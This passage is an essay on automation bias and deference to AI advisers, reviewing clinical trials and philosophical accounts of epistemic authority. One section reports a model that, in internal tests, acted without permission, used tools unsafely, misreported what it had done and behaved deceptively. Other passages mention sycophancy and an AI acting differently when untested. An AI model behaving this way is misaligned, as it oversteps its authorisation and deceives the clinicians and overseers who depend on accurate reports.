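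Bansal and colleagues also had the AI present the case for both answers when its confidence was fairly low. People agreed with it less often in those cases, but they weren't significantly more accurate overall; doubting the AI doesn't help people who can't find the right answer without it.

Explanations did little to help clinicians either. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* describes a study in which Jabbour and colleagues gave clinicians predictions from deliberately biased AI models. The clinicians were right 61.7 per cent of the time with the predictions alone and 63.9 per cent with explanations added. The difference could be due to chance, and both figures were below the clinicians' accuracy without AI.

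Language models can give explanations in ordinary prose, and the form of the explanation may matter. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) asked 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 patients each from short descriptions and scans. One group worked alone, and the other three saw advice from GPT-4 in different formats.

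| GPT-4's advice | Gain over radiologists working alone | Agreed with GPT-4 when its diagnosis and explanation were right | Agreed when both were wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One diagnosis, with little or no explanation | 5.0 points (could be chance) | 90% | 31% |
| Five diagnoses in order of likelihood | 2.5 points (could be chance) | 88% | 80% |
| One diagnosis, argued step by step | 12.2 points | 91% | 30% |

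(For the list of five, agreement means giving the first diagnosis on it.)

Radiologists who saw a list of five possible diagnoses followed wrong advice most often, even though the alternatives should have reminded them that the first diagnosis might be wrong. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that the list looks complete, so doctors stop thinking of diagnoses that aren't on it.

The step-by-step argument did best overall, but it doesn't seem to have worked by exposing GPT-4's mistakes. Radiologists who saw it agreed with wrong diagnoses about as often as those who saw hardly any explanation. They also accepted 94 per cent of right diagnoses when the argument contained errors, so they can't have been relying much on its details. Part of the gain came from better advice, because GPT-4 diagnosed 80 per cent of the patients correctly when it argued step by step and 75 per cent when it didn't. The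 advantage remained after one statistical adjustment for this, but disappeared when Spitzer and colleagues compared only patients for whom all three formats were right or all three were wrong. The figures for wrong advice also come from very few patients, only four in the step-by-step group.

### Making people think first

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, argue that people decide whether to follow an AI based on a general impression of how good it is, and rarely weigh each explanation it gives. As a remedy, they tested cognitive forcing, which means designing the task so that people have to think before they can accept the advice.

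In their experiment, 199 online workers looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate, and chose a substitute for it. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient in 75 per cent of the meals. The ordinary designs showed its suggestion and explanation immediately. The forcing designs required people to decide before seeing the advice and then revise, to wait 30 seconds for the advice, or to click a button to see it. The table gives the results for picking the ingredient.

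| | No AI | Advice shown at once | Forcing designs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Right when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Right over all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |

The three forcing designs reduced over-reliance considerably, but people still did much worse when the AI was wrong than people who had never seen its advice. When the measure also included the choice of substitute, over-reliance fell only from 30 to 26 per cent, which could be chance. The three designs didn't differ reliably from each other, so the experiment doesn't show that deciding before seeing the AI's advice works better than waiting for it.

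Accuracy over all meals hardly changed, which suggests that forcing also made people reject some good advice. The AI was wrong on a quarter of the meals. People who saw its advice at once were right on 8 per cent of those meals and 56 per cent of all meals, so they must have been right on about 72 per cent of the meals where the AI was right (¼ × 8 + ¾ × 72 = 56). The same calculation gives 67 per cent for people who used the forcing designs. Forcing therefore raised accuracy by 19 percentage points where the AI was wrong and lowered it by about 5 where the AI was right.

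With those effects, forcing improves overall accuracy only if the AI is right less than about 79 per cent of the time. With an AI that is right 90 per cent of the time, accuracy would fall by 0.9 × 5 − 0.1 × 19 = 2.6 points. The 5-point loss is a rough estimate and could be due to chance, but a hospital with a very accurate AI would need to check for it.

Forcing has other drawbacks. People rated these designs as more complex, though not more mentally demanding, and they tended to over-rely less on the designs they liked and trusted less. The designs also mainly helped people who enjoy hard thinking. When the AI was wrong, the share of this group who got both the ingredient and the substitute right rose from 2 to 11 per cent. For everyone else it rose from 3 to 6 per cent, which could be chance.

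### Warning signals

A warning signal could save effort by showing people which advice to check. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi and colleagues gave 72 physicians six written cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate, serious errors. One group also saw the model's accuracy on medical benchmarks and, for each case, a numerical rating with a traffic light. That group's diagnostic reasoning scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95 per cent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

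Three language models supplied the ratings. According to the trial's registered plan, they were Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1, so the model that gave the advice also helped rate it. The light was red if the three models' average confidence was below ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy, green if it was 100 per cent, and orange in between.

The 7.6-point gain is encouraging because both groups had training in AI, and in the team's earlier trial flawed advice lowered physicians' scores despite such training. But the gain is an average over cases with right and wrong advice. If it came entirely from the three flawed cases, it was about 15 points on each. If the lights also made physicians doubt good advice, the gain on the flawed cases was larger. The comparison also can't separate the effect of the lights from that of the benchmark figure.

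The researchers put the errors into the advice deliberately, which probably made them easier for the raters to catch than natural errors. GPT-5.1 might never have made these mistakes itself. When a model makes its own mistake, whatever misled it is likely to distort its rating too, and other models trained on similar text may share the error.

A wrong rating can do more harm than no rating, because people check advice less carefully when it has a green light. Suppose a doctor catches 40 of an AI's 100 errors without ratings. With them, she catches 60 per cent of the errors marked red but only 10 per cent of those marked green. If the raters mark 80 of the errors red, she catches 48 + 2 = 50. If they mark only 50 red, she catches 30 + 5 = 35, fewer than she would without ratings. On these figures, the raters have to mark more than 60 of the 100 errors red for her to catch more than she would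 alone. She is also more likely to reject good advice when it is marked red.

Qazi and colleagues planned to keep a standard safety warning next to green lights, which may limit the damage. Before relying on the lights, a hospital would still need to test them on the AI's naturally occurring errors.

### Who goes first

Doctors can also avoid being swayed by an AI if they form their own opinion before they see its answer. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) tested this in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*. They randomly assigned 70 American clinicians to see GPT-4's analysis first or to write their own first, using the same six cases as Goh and colleagues. They instructed GPT-4 to analyse each case, compare its analysis with the clinician's, list where the two disagreed and criticise each diagnosis.

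Clinicians scored 85 per cent when the AI went first and 82 per cent when they went first, a difference that could be due to chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to a patient, the AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher (95 per cent confidence interval 1.1 to 16). Neither group did better than the AI alone, which scored 87 per cent.

Both groups did better than clinicians without AI, who scored 75 per cent. That score comes from the answers one group wrote before seeing the AI's analysis. Clinicians were randomly assigned to the groups, so it is a fair comparison for the group that saw the AI's analysis first. The group that answered first was revising its own work, so some of its gain may have come from thinking about the case twice. Clinicians in that group improved their diagnosis and next steps in 52 of 146 cases and made them worse in 12.

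In the earlier trial by Goh and colleagues, access to ordinary GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' scores. Everett and colleagues credit their new instructions for the different result. That is plausible, but their participants were also more used to AI. Only 8 per cent had never used a chatbot-like system, compared with 32 per cent in the earlier trial.

In the experiments by Lopez and colleagues, putting the clinician first also let the clinician's answer influence the AI. Clinicians pasted their own analysis into the chat along with the case, and GPT-4 had instructions to ignore it at first. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's supposedly independent list included all three of the clinician's diagnoses 48 per cent of the time. When the AI went first, this happened in 3 per cent of cases. Hospital software could prevent this by recording the clinician's answer but sending the AI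 only the case.

The trial's results favour showing clinicians the AI's answer before they form their own, at least when the AI is as accurate as GPT-4 was on these cases. The trial didn't include deliberately wrong advice, so it can't show how well forming their own judgement first protects clinicians when the AI is mistaken.

### Criticism in place of an answer

An AI can also comment on a person's plan without offering one of its own. In the early 1980s Perry Miller built ATTENDING, a program that asked anaesthetists how they intended to manage a patient and then pointed out the risks. The doctor has to think first and has no answer to copy.

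Robert Korom and colleagues (2025) tested a language model in Nairobi clinics that checked clinicians' notes in the background and interrupted them only when it found a serious problem. Doctors who later reviewed a sample of the visits found 16 per cent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 per cent fewer treatment errors among clinicians with the tool than among those without it. Fewer errors don't guarantee healthier patients, and OpenAI, which made the model, took part in the study.

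A tool that criticizes a clinician's plan can still mislead. Clinicians may take its silence as approval and miss a problem it failed to flag, which is an omission error. A sycophantic model may also approve a bad plan. Everett and colleagues could not measure how much criticism helps by itself, because their system also gave its own diagnoses.

Researchers may also need a different way to measure this kind of help. Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues (2025) object in *Over-Relying on Reliance* that most studies record only whether a doctor accepted or rejected the AI's answer. A doctor may adopt one part of a recommendation and ignore the rest. Even a wrong diagnosis from the AI might prompt her to order a useful test, but a study that scored only her agreement with the AI would count this as a failure.

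### Referring the uncertain cases

The remedies so far all leave a person to judge the AI's advice in every case. A hospital could instead let the AI decide the cases where it is confident and refer the rest to a doctor, who would judge them without seeing the AI's answer.

Christian Leibig and colleagues (2022) used old mammograms from German breast screening to simulate dividing the work between AI and radiologists. The AI alone was less accurate than the average radiologist. But when it handled only the roughly 63 per cent of mammograms it was confident about, the combination found more of the cancers than radiologists alone (by 2.6 percentage points) and correctly cleared more of the healthy women (by 1.0 point). This is evidence of complementarity, though only from a simulation.

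Referring the cases an AI is unsure about to a doctor works if the AI's confidence separates easy cases from hard ones and the doctor is better than the AI at the hard ones. Suppose an AI is right in 900 of 1,000 cases. It is confident in 800, of which it gets 776 right, and unsure in 200, of which it gets 124 right. If a doctor takes those 200 and gets 150 right, the total rises to 926. But if the AI's confidence is unrelated to its accuracy, the AI will be right in 90 per cent of the referred cases too, and a doctor who is right in 80 per cent of them will lower the total to 880.

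Developers can also train a system to compensate for doctors' weaknesses. Everett and colleagues describe one that Wilder and colleagues trained to detect breast cancer that has spread to the lymph nodes. It learned to be most accurate where pathologists are weakest and to defer to them elsewhere.

The main danger is a confident mistake. In the example, the AI is wrong in 24 of its confident cases, and no doctor looks at them. A hospital could have doctors read a random sample of the confident cases. This would show how often the AI misses something and keep the doctors in practice on ordinary patients.

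### The legal duty of oversight

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act will require providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware that they may tend to over-rely on the output, which the article calls automation bias.

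These duties were due to apply to most high-risk systems from August 2026. An amending law that came into force in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses the Act lists, such as helping judges research and interpret facts and law, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety rules.

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), the legal scholar Ben Green examined 41 such policies and argued that they rely on people to judge when an algorithm is wrong, which experiments show most people do poorly. He thinks these policies can also do harm, because an agency can defend a faulty algorithm by pointing to the official who is supposed to check it, and then blame that official when something goes wrong.

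His objection is strong against the part of Article 14 about awareness. Warning people about anchoring doesn't reduce it, and there is little reason to expect awareness of automation bias to work much better. The objection is weaker against the article as a whole, because the duty to make oversight effective falls first on the system's designers. A provider could try to meet that duty with a forcing step, a well-tested warning signal or a rule for referring uncertain cases.

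Green proposes that an agency should have to show that its planned oversight works before it uses an algorithm. For a bail algorithm, a court could run a trial period and measure whether judges' overrides reduce missed court dates and new arrests. Angelova and colleagues measured this and found that most judges' overrides did not.

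## What must an AI adviser have besides accuracy?

Most people who take expert advice can't check it. A patient needs a doctor largely because she can't tell for herself whether a diagnosis is right. Many people who consult an AI are in the same position. Philosophers have long debated what could justify deferring to an adviser whose advice you can't check.

### Doing better by following

In *The Problem of Authority*, the legal philosopher Joseph Raz asks what could justify submitting to someone else's will. His answer, the normal justification thesis, is that an authority is normally legitimate if following it helps people act on the reasons they already have better than relying on their own judgement would. For example, a pilot landing in fog already wants to avoid other aircraft, and does so more reliably by obeying air traffic control.

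Raz also requires that people be able to know the authority is legitimate, according to Placani's *Joseph Raz’s Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*. An AI could therefore judge much better than its users and still fail his test if they had no way to find out how good it was.

In her book *Epistemic Authority*, the philosopher Linda Zagzebski extends Raz's account from action to belief. Suppose I conscientiously judge that I am more likely to reach the truth by believing what an authority believes than by working it out myself. Zagzebski holds that the authority's belief should then replace my own reasons instead of being one more reason to weigh. I still have my reasons, but I stop counting them, just as a driver at a red light doesn't weigh the law against being late. Zagzebski thinks even thermometers and GPS are authorities in this sense, so an AI system could be one too.

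The main argument for replacement is that if an authority is right more often than I am, then whenever I side with myself against it, I am relying on the less accurate judge. Zagzebski also cites an experiment in which a light flashes green 75 per cent of the time and red otherwise. People tend to guess green 75 per cent of the time, so if the order is random, they are right about 62 per cent of the time (0.75² + 0.25²). Rats always choose green and are right 75 per cent of the time.

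### Authority or adviser?

Lackey (2018), in *Experts and Peer Disagreement*, rejects the view that an authority's word should replace a person's other reasons. She imagines a churchgoer whose pastor, a trusted moral authority, tells her that women are morally inferior to men. If his word replaces all her other reasons, she has no reason left to find the claim outrageous. Zagzebski answers that an outrageous claim can show that someone is not an authority after all, as when a doctor prescribes 4,000 pills an hour. Lackey objects that the patient can notice this only by weighing the doctor's word against what she already knows.

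Lackey also argues that the rat case shows, at most, that we should always follow a more accurate authority. We could do that and still keep our own evidence, as long as the authority's word always outweighed it. She adds that we would do even better to follow the authority except when we are certain it is wrong. That is true only for people who are usually right when they feel certain. Most of the judges who overruled the bail algorithm would have done better to follow it, and many of them presumably felt certain.

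Lackey proposes an adviser in place of an authority. We treat an adviser's word as strong evidence and weigh it with the other evidence, as jurors are supposed to do with expert witnesses.

Whether a doctor treats an AI as an authority or an adviser can change what happens to a patient. Suppose a doctor starts with even odds that a patient has pneumonia, and an AI that is right for 95 per cent of patients with pneumonia and 95 per cent of those without it gives a negative result. If she relies on that result alone, she puts the chance of pneumonia at 5 per cent. But suppose she has also noticed a sign that wasn't in the AI's data and is three times as common in patients with pneumonia as in others. Counting the sign as well makes the odds 3:19, or about 14 per cent. If treatment is warranted above 10 per cent, she should treat him only if she counts the sign. However, if the AI had already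 used the sign, she would be counting it twice.

Some philosophers still defend a limited form of replacement. Hexsel argues that a layperson can rationally disagree with an authority only in a narrow range of cases.

### Deferring to an AI

Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, applies this debate to AI and sides with Lackey. He grants that replacement is especially tempting when a system is very accurate, but he thinks the objections to it are stronger for AI than for human experts. Users may assume that such a system has already considered everything they know. It may give no reasons, and it doesn't hesitate or show self-doubt when it is out of its depth. Lange would have users defer to a proven system by default, and hold back or reconsider in four situations:

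- The question lies outside the area in which the system has shown that it is reliable.
- There is evidence of systematic bias or repeated errors.
- A comparably reliable human or AI disagrees.
- The user has independent reasons that the AI plausibly didn't consider.

He thinks few current systems meet the standard for deference, though some medical imaging systems come close.

The exception for independent reasons is the easiest one for a biased user to abuse. Kunda's work suggests that people who dislike an answer will usually find a reason to doubt it. The exception is safer if it covers only facts that someone else could verify, such as an allergy missing from the patient's file. Lange suggests giving the AI the new information and asking again. The user should state the fact without saying what answer she hopes for, because a sycophantic AI may give her that answer.

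In *Experts or Authorities?* (2024), Ferrario, Facchini and Termine deny that an AI system can be an expert, however accurate it is. On their view, a person who has successfully made the system their own forms a hybrid with it that can be both an expert and an authority. This fits how hospitals use AI, but the experiments on human-AI combinations show that the combination is often less accurate than the AI alone, so a patient can't assume that the hybrid deserves more trust.

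### How a novice can choose

All these views require the user to recognise a good adviser. Plato asked whether someone who isn't a doctor can tell a real doctor from a pretender. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, considers a modern version, in which a novice must choose between two experts who disagree. He lists five kinds of evidence the novice could use: the experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, credentials and other assessments of the experts, their interests and biases, and their track records.

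Novices usually can't follow the technical parts of an argument, but they may notice that one expert answers every objection and the other doesn't. Goldman considers this a fair sign of greater knowledge. Quick, smooth replies are a weaker sign, because skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can seem better informed than they are. A chatbot answers almost everything quickly and smoothly, so users can infer very little about its knowledge from its manner. Biased users also tend to judge an argument more favorably when it supports what they already believe, as the Stanford students did with the studies of capital punishment.

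Agreement between experts adds evidence only if they are at least partly independent. Goldman's example is a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes, so a thousand followers are no better evidence than the guru alone. More precisely, a second expert's agreement adds evidence only if the second is more likely to agree when the first is right than when the first is wrong.

Suppose one mole in ten is cancerous, and an AI flags 90 per cent of cancerous moles and 10 per cent of harmless ones. A flagged mole then has a 50 per cent chance of being cancerous. If a second, equally good AI makes independent errors and also flags the mole, the chance rises to 90 per cent. But if the second AI agrees with 95 per cent of the first one's correct flags and 60 per cent of its false ones, the chance rises only to about 61 per cent. If it agrees equally often with correct and false flags, the chance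 stays at 50 per cent. Coady argues in *When experts disagree* that Goldman's principle is not true in general. For instance, it might fail if followers are good at choosing whom to follow. But two chatbots that learned from much the same text haven't chosen each other, so their agreement deserves some suspicion.

A biased user can also keep asking different AI systems until one agrees. If each of five independent systems has a 20 per cent chance of wrongly supporting the user's view, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67 per cent.

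Credentials are harder for the user to distort, because someone else awards them. But a patient can infer more about a doctor from a medical licence than about an AI from an exam score, because a person who has passed the exams and trained on a ward can usually tell when a patient has left something out. In the trial by Bean and colleagues, exam scores were a poor guide to how people fared with the chatbots.

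Evidence about interests is often easy to get. Goldman cites a 1999 study in which Mark Friedberg and colleagues examined published research on new cancer drugs. They found that 38 per cent of the studies sponsored by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 per cent of those sponsored by drug companies. Some of the difference could arise because companies study their more promising drugs. Lange suggests that AI systems work without such social and economic pressures. An AI earns no salary, but the company that trains it wants to keep its customers, and users can't see how that affected the training.

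### Track records, rare events and new models

Goldman thinks a track record may be the novice's best evidence. An ordinary person today can't check a forecast that there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone standing in Santa Fe on that day can. Someone who repeatedly makes such forecasts correctly must know something the novice doesn't.

A track record is especially useful to a biased user because someone else can keep it. The user's own impression of the AI's accuracy isn't a substitute, because hindsight bias distorts it and even doctors who see every outcome can miss an AI's mistakes. Someone has to record the advice before the outcome is known and count every case.

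Even a careful record is weak evidence about rare errors. If an adviser makes no grave mistake in *n* comparable cases, the true rate of such mistakes could still be as high as about 3/*n*, with 95 per cent confidence. After 300 cases without a grave mistake, the rate could be one in 100. To show that it is below one in 10,000, a hospital would need about 30,000 cases without a grave mistake. A system with high overall accuracy can also fail completely on one kind of patient. For example, a system that is right in 99 per cent of cases could be wrong about everyone with a disease that affects one patient in 200.

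A hospital that uses an AI for 20,000 patients a year would need 18 months to collect those 30,000 cases, and by then the developer may well have replaced the model. The old record is only weak evidence about the new version, which may be better on average but worse in some respects. Hospitals can reduce this problem by refusing automatic updates and pooling their results. Thirty hospitals of that size could together collect the cases in under three weeks.

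### Whose interests does it serve?

An accurate system may still not do what its user wants. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that, in internal tests, the model sometimes carried on with a task without asking for permission, used outside tools when that was unsafe, and gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model showed more deceptive behaviour than its predecessor.

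The new model had improved in other ways, such as being less likely to give up when a task became difficult. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between persistence and staying within authorised limits. According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures*, the company plans to keep the base model and train it further.

This account comes from the company itself and concerns a model built to carry out long tasks, not just to give advice. But an adviser's inaccurate reports about its own work would also matter. Suppose a doctor asks an AI to check every trial of a drug, and it reads three but says it has read them all. The doctor will give its recommendation far more weight than it deserves, and if the recommendation happens to be right, a score for correct recommendations won't show the fault.

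An AI can also work as intended but serve someone other than the person it advises. An insurer could use a very accurate model to predict which patients won't appeal if it refuses to pay for their treatment. Before relying on an AI, a patient needs to know who chose its goal, as well as how often it is right.

### Being convinced is weak evidence

*AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., June 2026) found that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. Neither task is much like giving medical advice, but the results suggest that people should be careful about treating their own conviction as a sign that an AI is right.

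If an adviser can convince people of almost anything, the fact that it has convinced them is little evidence that its claim is true. Suppose half the claims an adviser argues for are true. A clumsy adviser convinces people of 60 per cent of the true claims and 10 per cent of the false ones, so a claim it convinces them of has an 86 per cent chance of being true. A highly persuasive adviser convinces them of 90 per cent of the true claims and 80 per cent of the false ones, which lowers that chance to 53 per cent.

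This is a difficulty for Lackey's view that, even when we can't tell which expert is more reliable, we can tell who explains things clearly, listens well and takes our concerns seriously. These are sensible things to look for in a hospital's ethics consultant, but developers can train a chatbot to do all of them whether or not its advice is good. Zagzebski's user is less exposed to persuasion, because she judges the adviser by its record and then doesn't weigh its arguments. However, that protects her only if she chose a good adviser.

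A user can partly protect herself by deciding beforehand what evidence would change her mind, then checking whether the AI has supplied that evidence or just a persuasive case.

### One model in many places

People's errors partly cancel out only when several people judge the same case. A defendant whose sentence is two years too long gets no benefit when another judge is lenient with someone else.

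When many people rely on the same AI model, its mistakes can affect all of them at once. Suppose each of 1,000 doctors independently has a 5 per cent chance of holding a mistaken belief about a drug, and each doctor who holds it harms 10 patients. On average, 500 patients would be harmed, and the number would almost always be between 300 and 700. If all 1,000 doctors instead follow one AI that has a 5 per cent chance of making the same mistake, the average is still 500, but there is a 95 per cent chance that nobody is harmed and a 5 per cent chance that 10,000 patients are.

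The concentrated risk is worse if hospitals can't cope with so many injured patients at once. The mistake may also take longer to discover, because no doctor nearby is doing anything different. But the developer can correct it everywhere with one update, while correcting 50 scattered doctors could take years.

### Whose costs, and who answers?

An AI that recommends treatment, instead of just giving a probability, has applied a threshold for action, and that threshold depends on what somebody stands to lose from a wrong decision. A company that fears lawsuits might train its chatbot to send anyone with a risk of at least 1 per cent to hospital. A patient who dreads hospitals might reasonably set the threshold at 5 per cent. If her risk was 3 per cent, the chatbot would give her bad advice even with a perfect estimate. It would also fail Raz's test, under which following an authority must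 help people act on the reasons that apply to *them*. She can avoid part of this problem by asking for the probability and deciding for herself.

Someone who would do better by following an adviser may still not owe the adviser obedience. The philosopher Stephen Darwall objects in *Authority, Accountability, and Preemption* (2011) that better results are the wrong kind of reason for authority. A neighbour who knows more about gardening than I do has no right to order me to prune my roses. The objection matters most when an AI decides for people instead of advising them. If a court lets an algorithm set bail, the algorithm's accuracy alone doesn't give it the right to decide whether a defendant goes to jail. The court needs legal authority for the decision and an official who is answerable for it.

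An adviser who is answerable for a claim must be able to answer questions about it. Lackey describes an oncologist, Matilda, who tells a patient that he has pancreatic cancer. Her only basis is that a competent colleague has just told her so. The diagnosis is correct, but Matilda can't explain it and hasn't seen the test results. Lackey thinks she isn't in a position to assert it as an expert. A doctor who passes on an AI's unexplained diagnosis is in much the same position.

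Someone must also answer for any harm. An AI can't pay compensation or lose a licence, so responsibility has to fall on the doctor, the hospital or the developer. Juries tend to blame the doctor, who often has the least power to fix the model. Making developers liable for faults that only they can correct would give them a stronger reason to look for such faults.

### Human advisers fail these tests too

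Human experts also have their own interests, as with the forensic psychologists who favoured the side that hired them. Some abuse their patients' trust. Lackey, as Forrai notes in *Episztemikus tekintély*, cites doctors who touched female patients inappropriately, and argues that such abuse becomes possible when people let an expert's word replace their own reasons. Hexsel replies that his narrower version of this deference doesn't leave people at the mercy of predatory experts.

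Most patients never see their doctor's track record either. A doctor who sees 4,000 patients a year would need more than seven years to reach 30,000 cases, and her skills might change in that time. Doctors who trained on the same textbooks can make the same mistake, and a surgeon may recommend an operation based on his own attitude to risk rather than the patient's.

It would therefore be unfair to reject an AI for failing a test that human advisers also fail. But institutions such as licensing, professional duties and malpractice law compensate for some of doctors' failings, and the institutions that govern AI are much newer. An AI can also change overnight in every hospital at once, unlike human advisers.

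An AI is easier to test than a human adviser for some of the same faults. A hospital can ask an AI, but not a surgeon, about the same patient a thousand times, varying only how much the operation would pay, and see whether the recommendation changes. Even if it doesn't, the system might behave differently when it isn't being tested.
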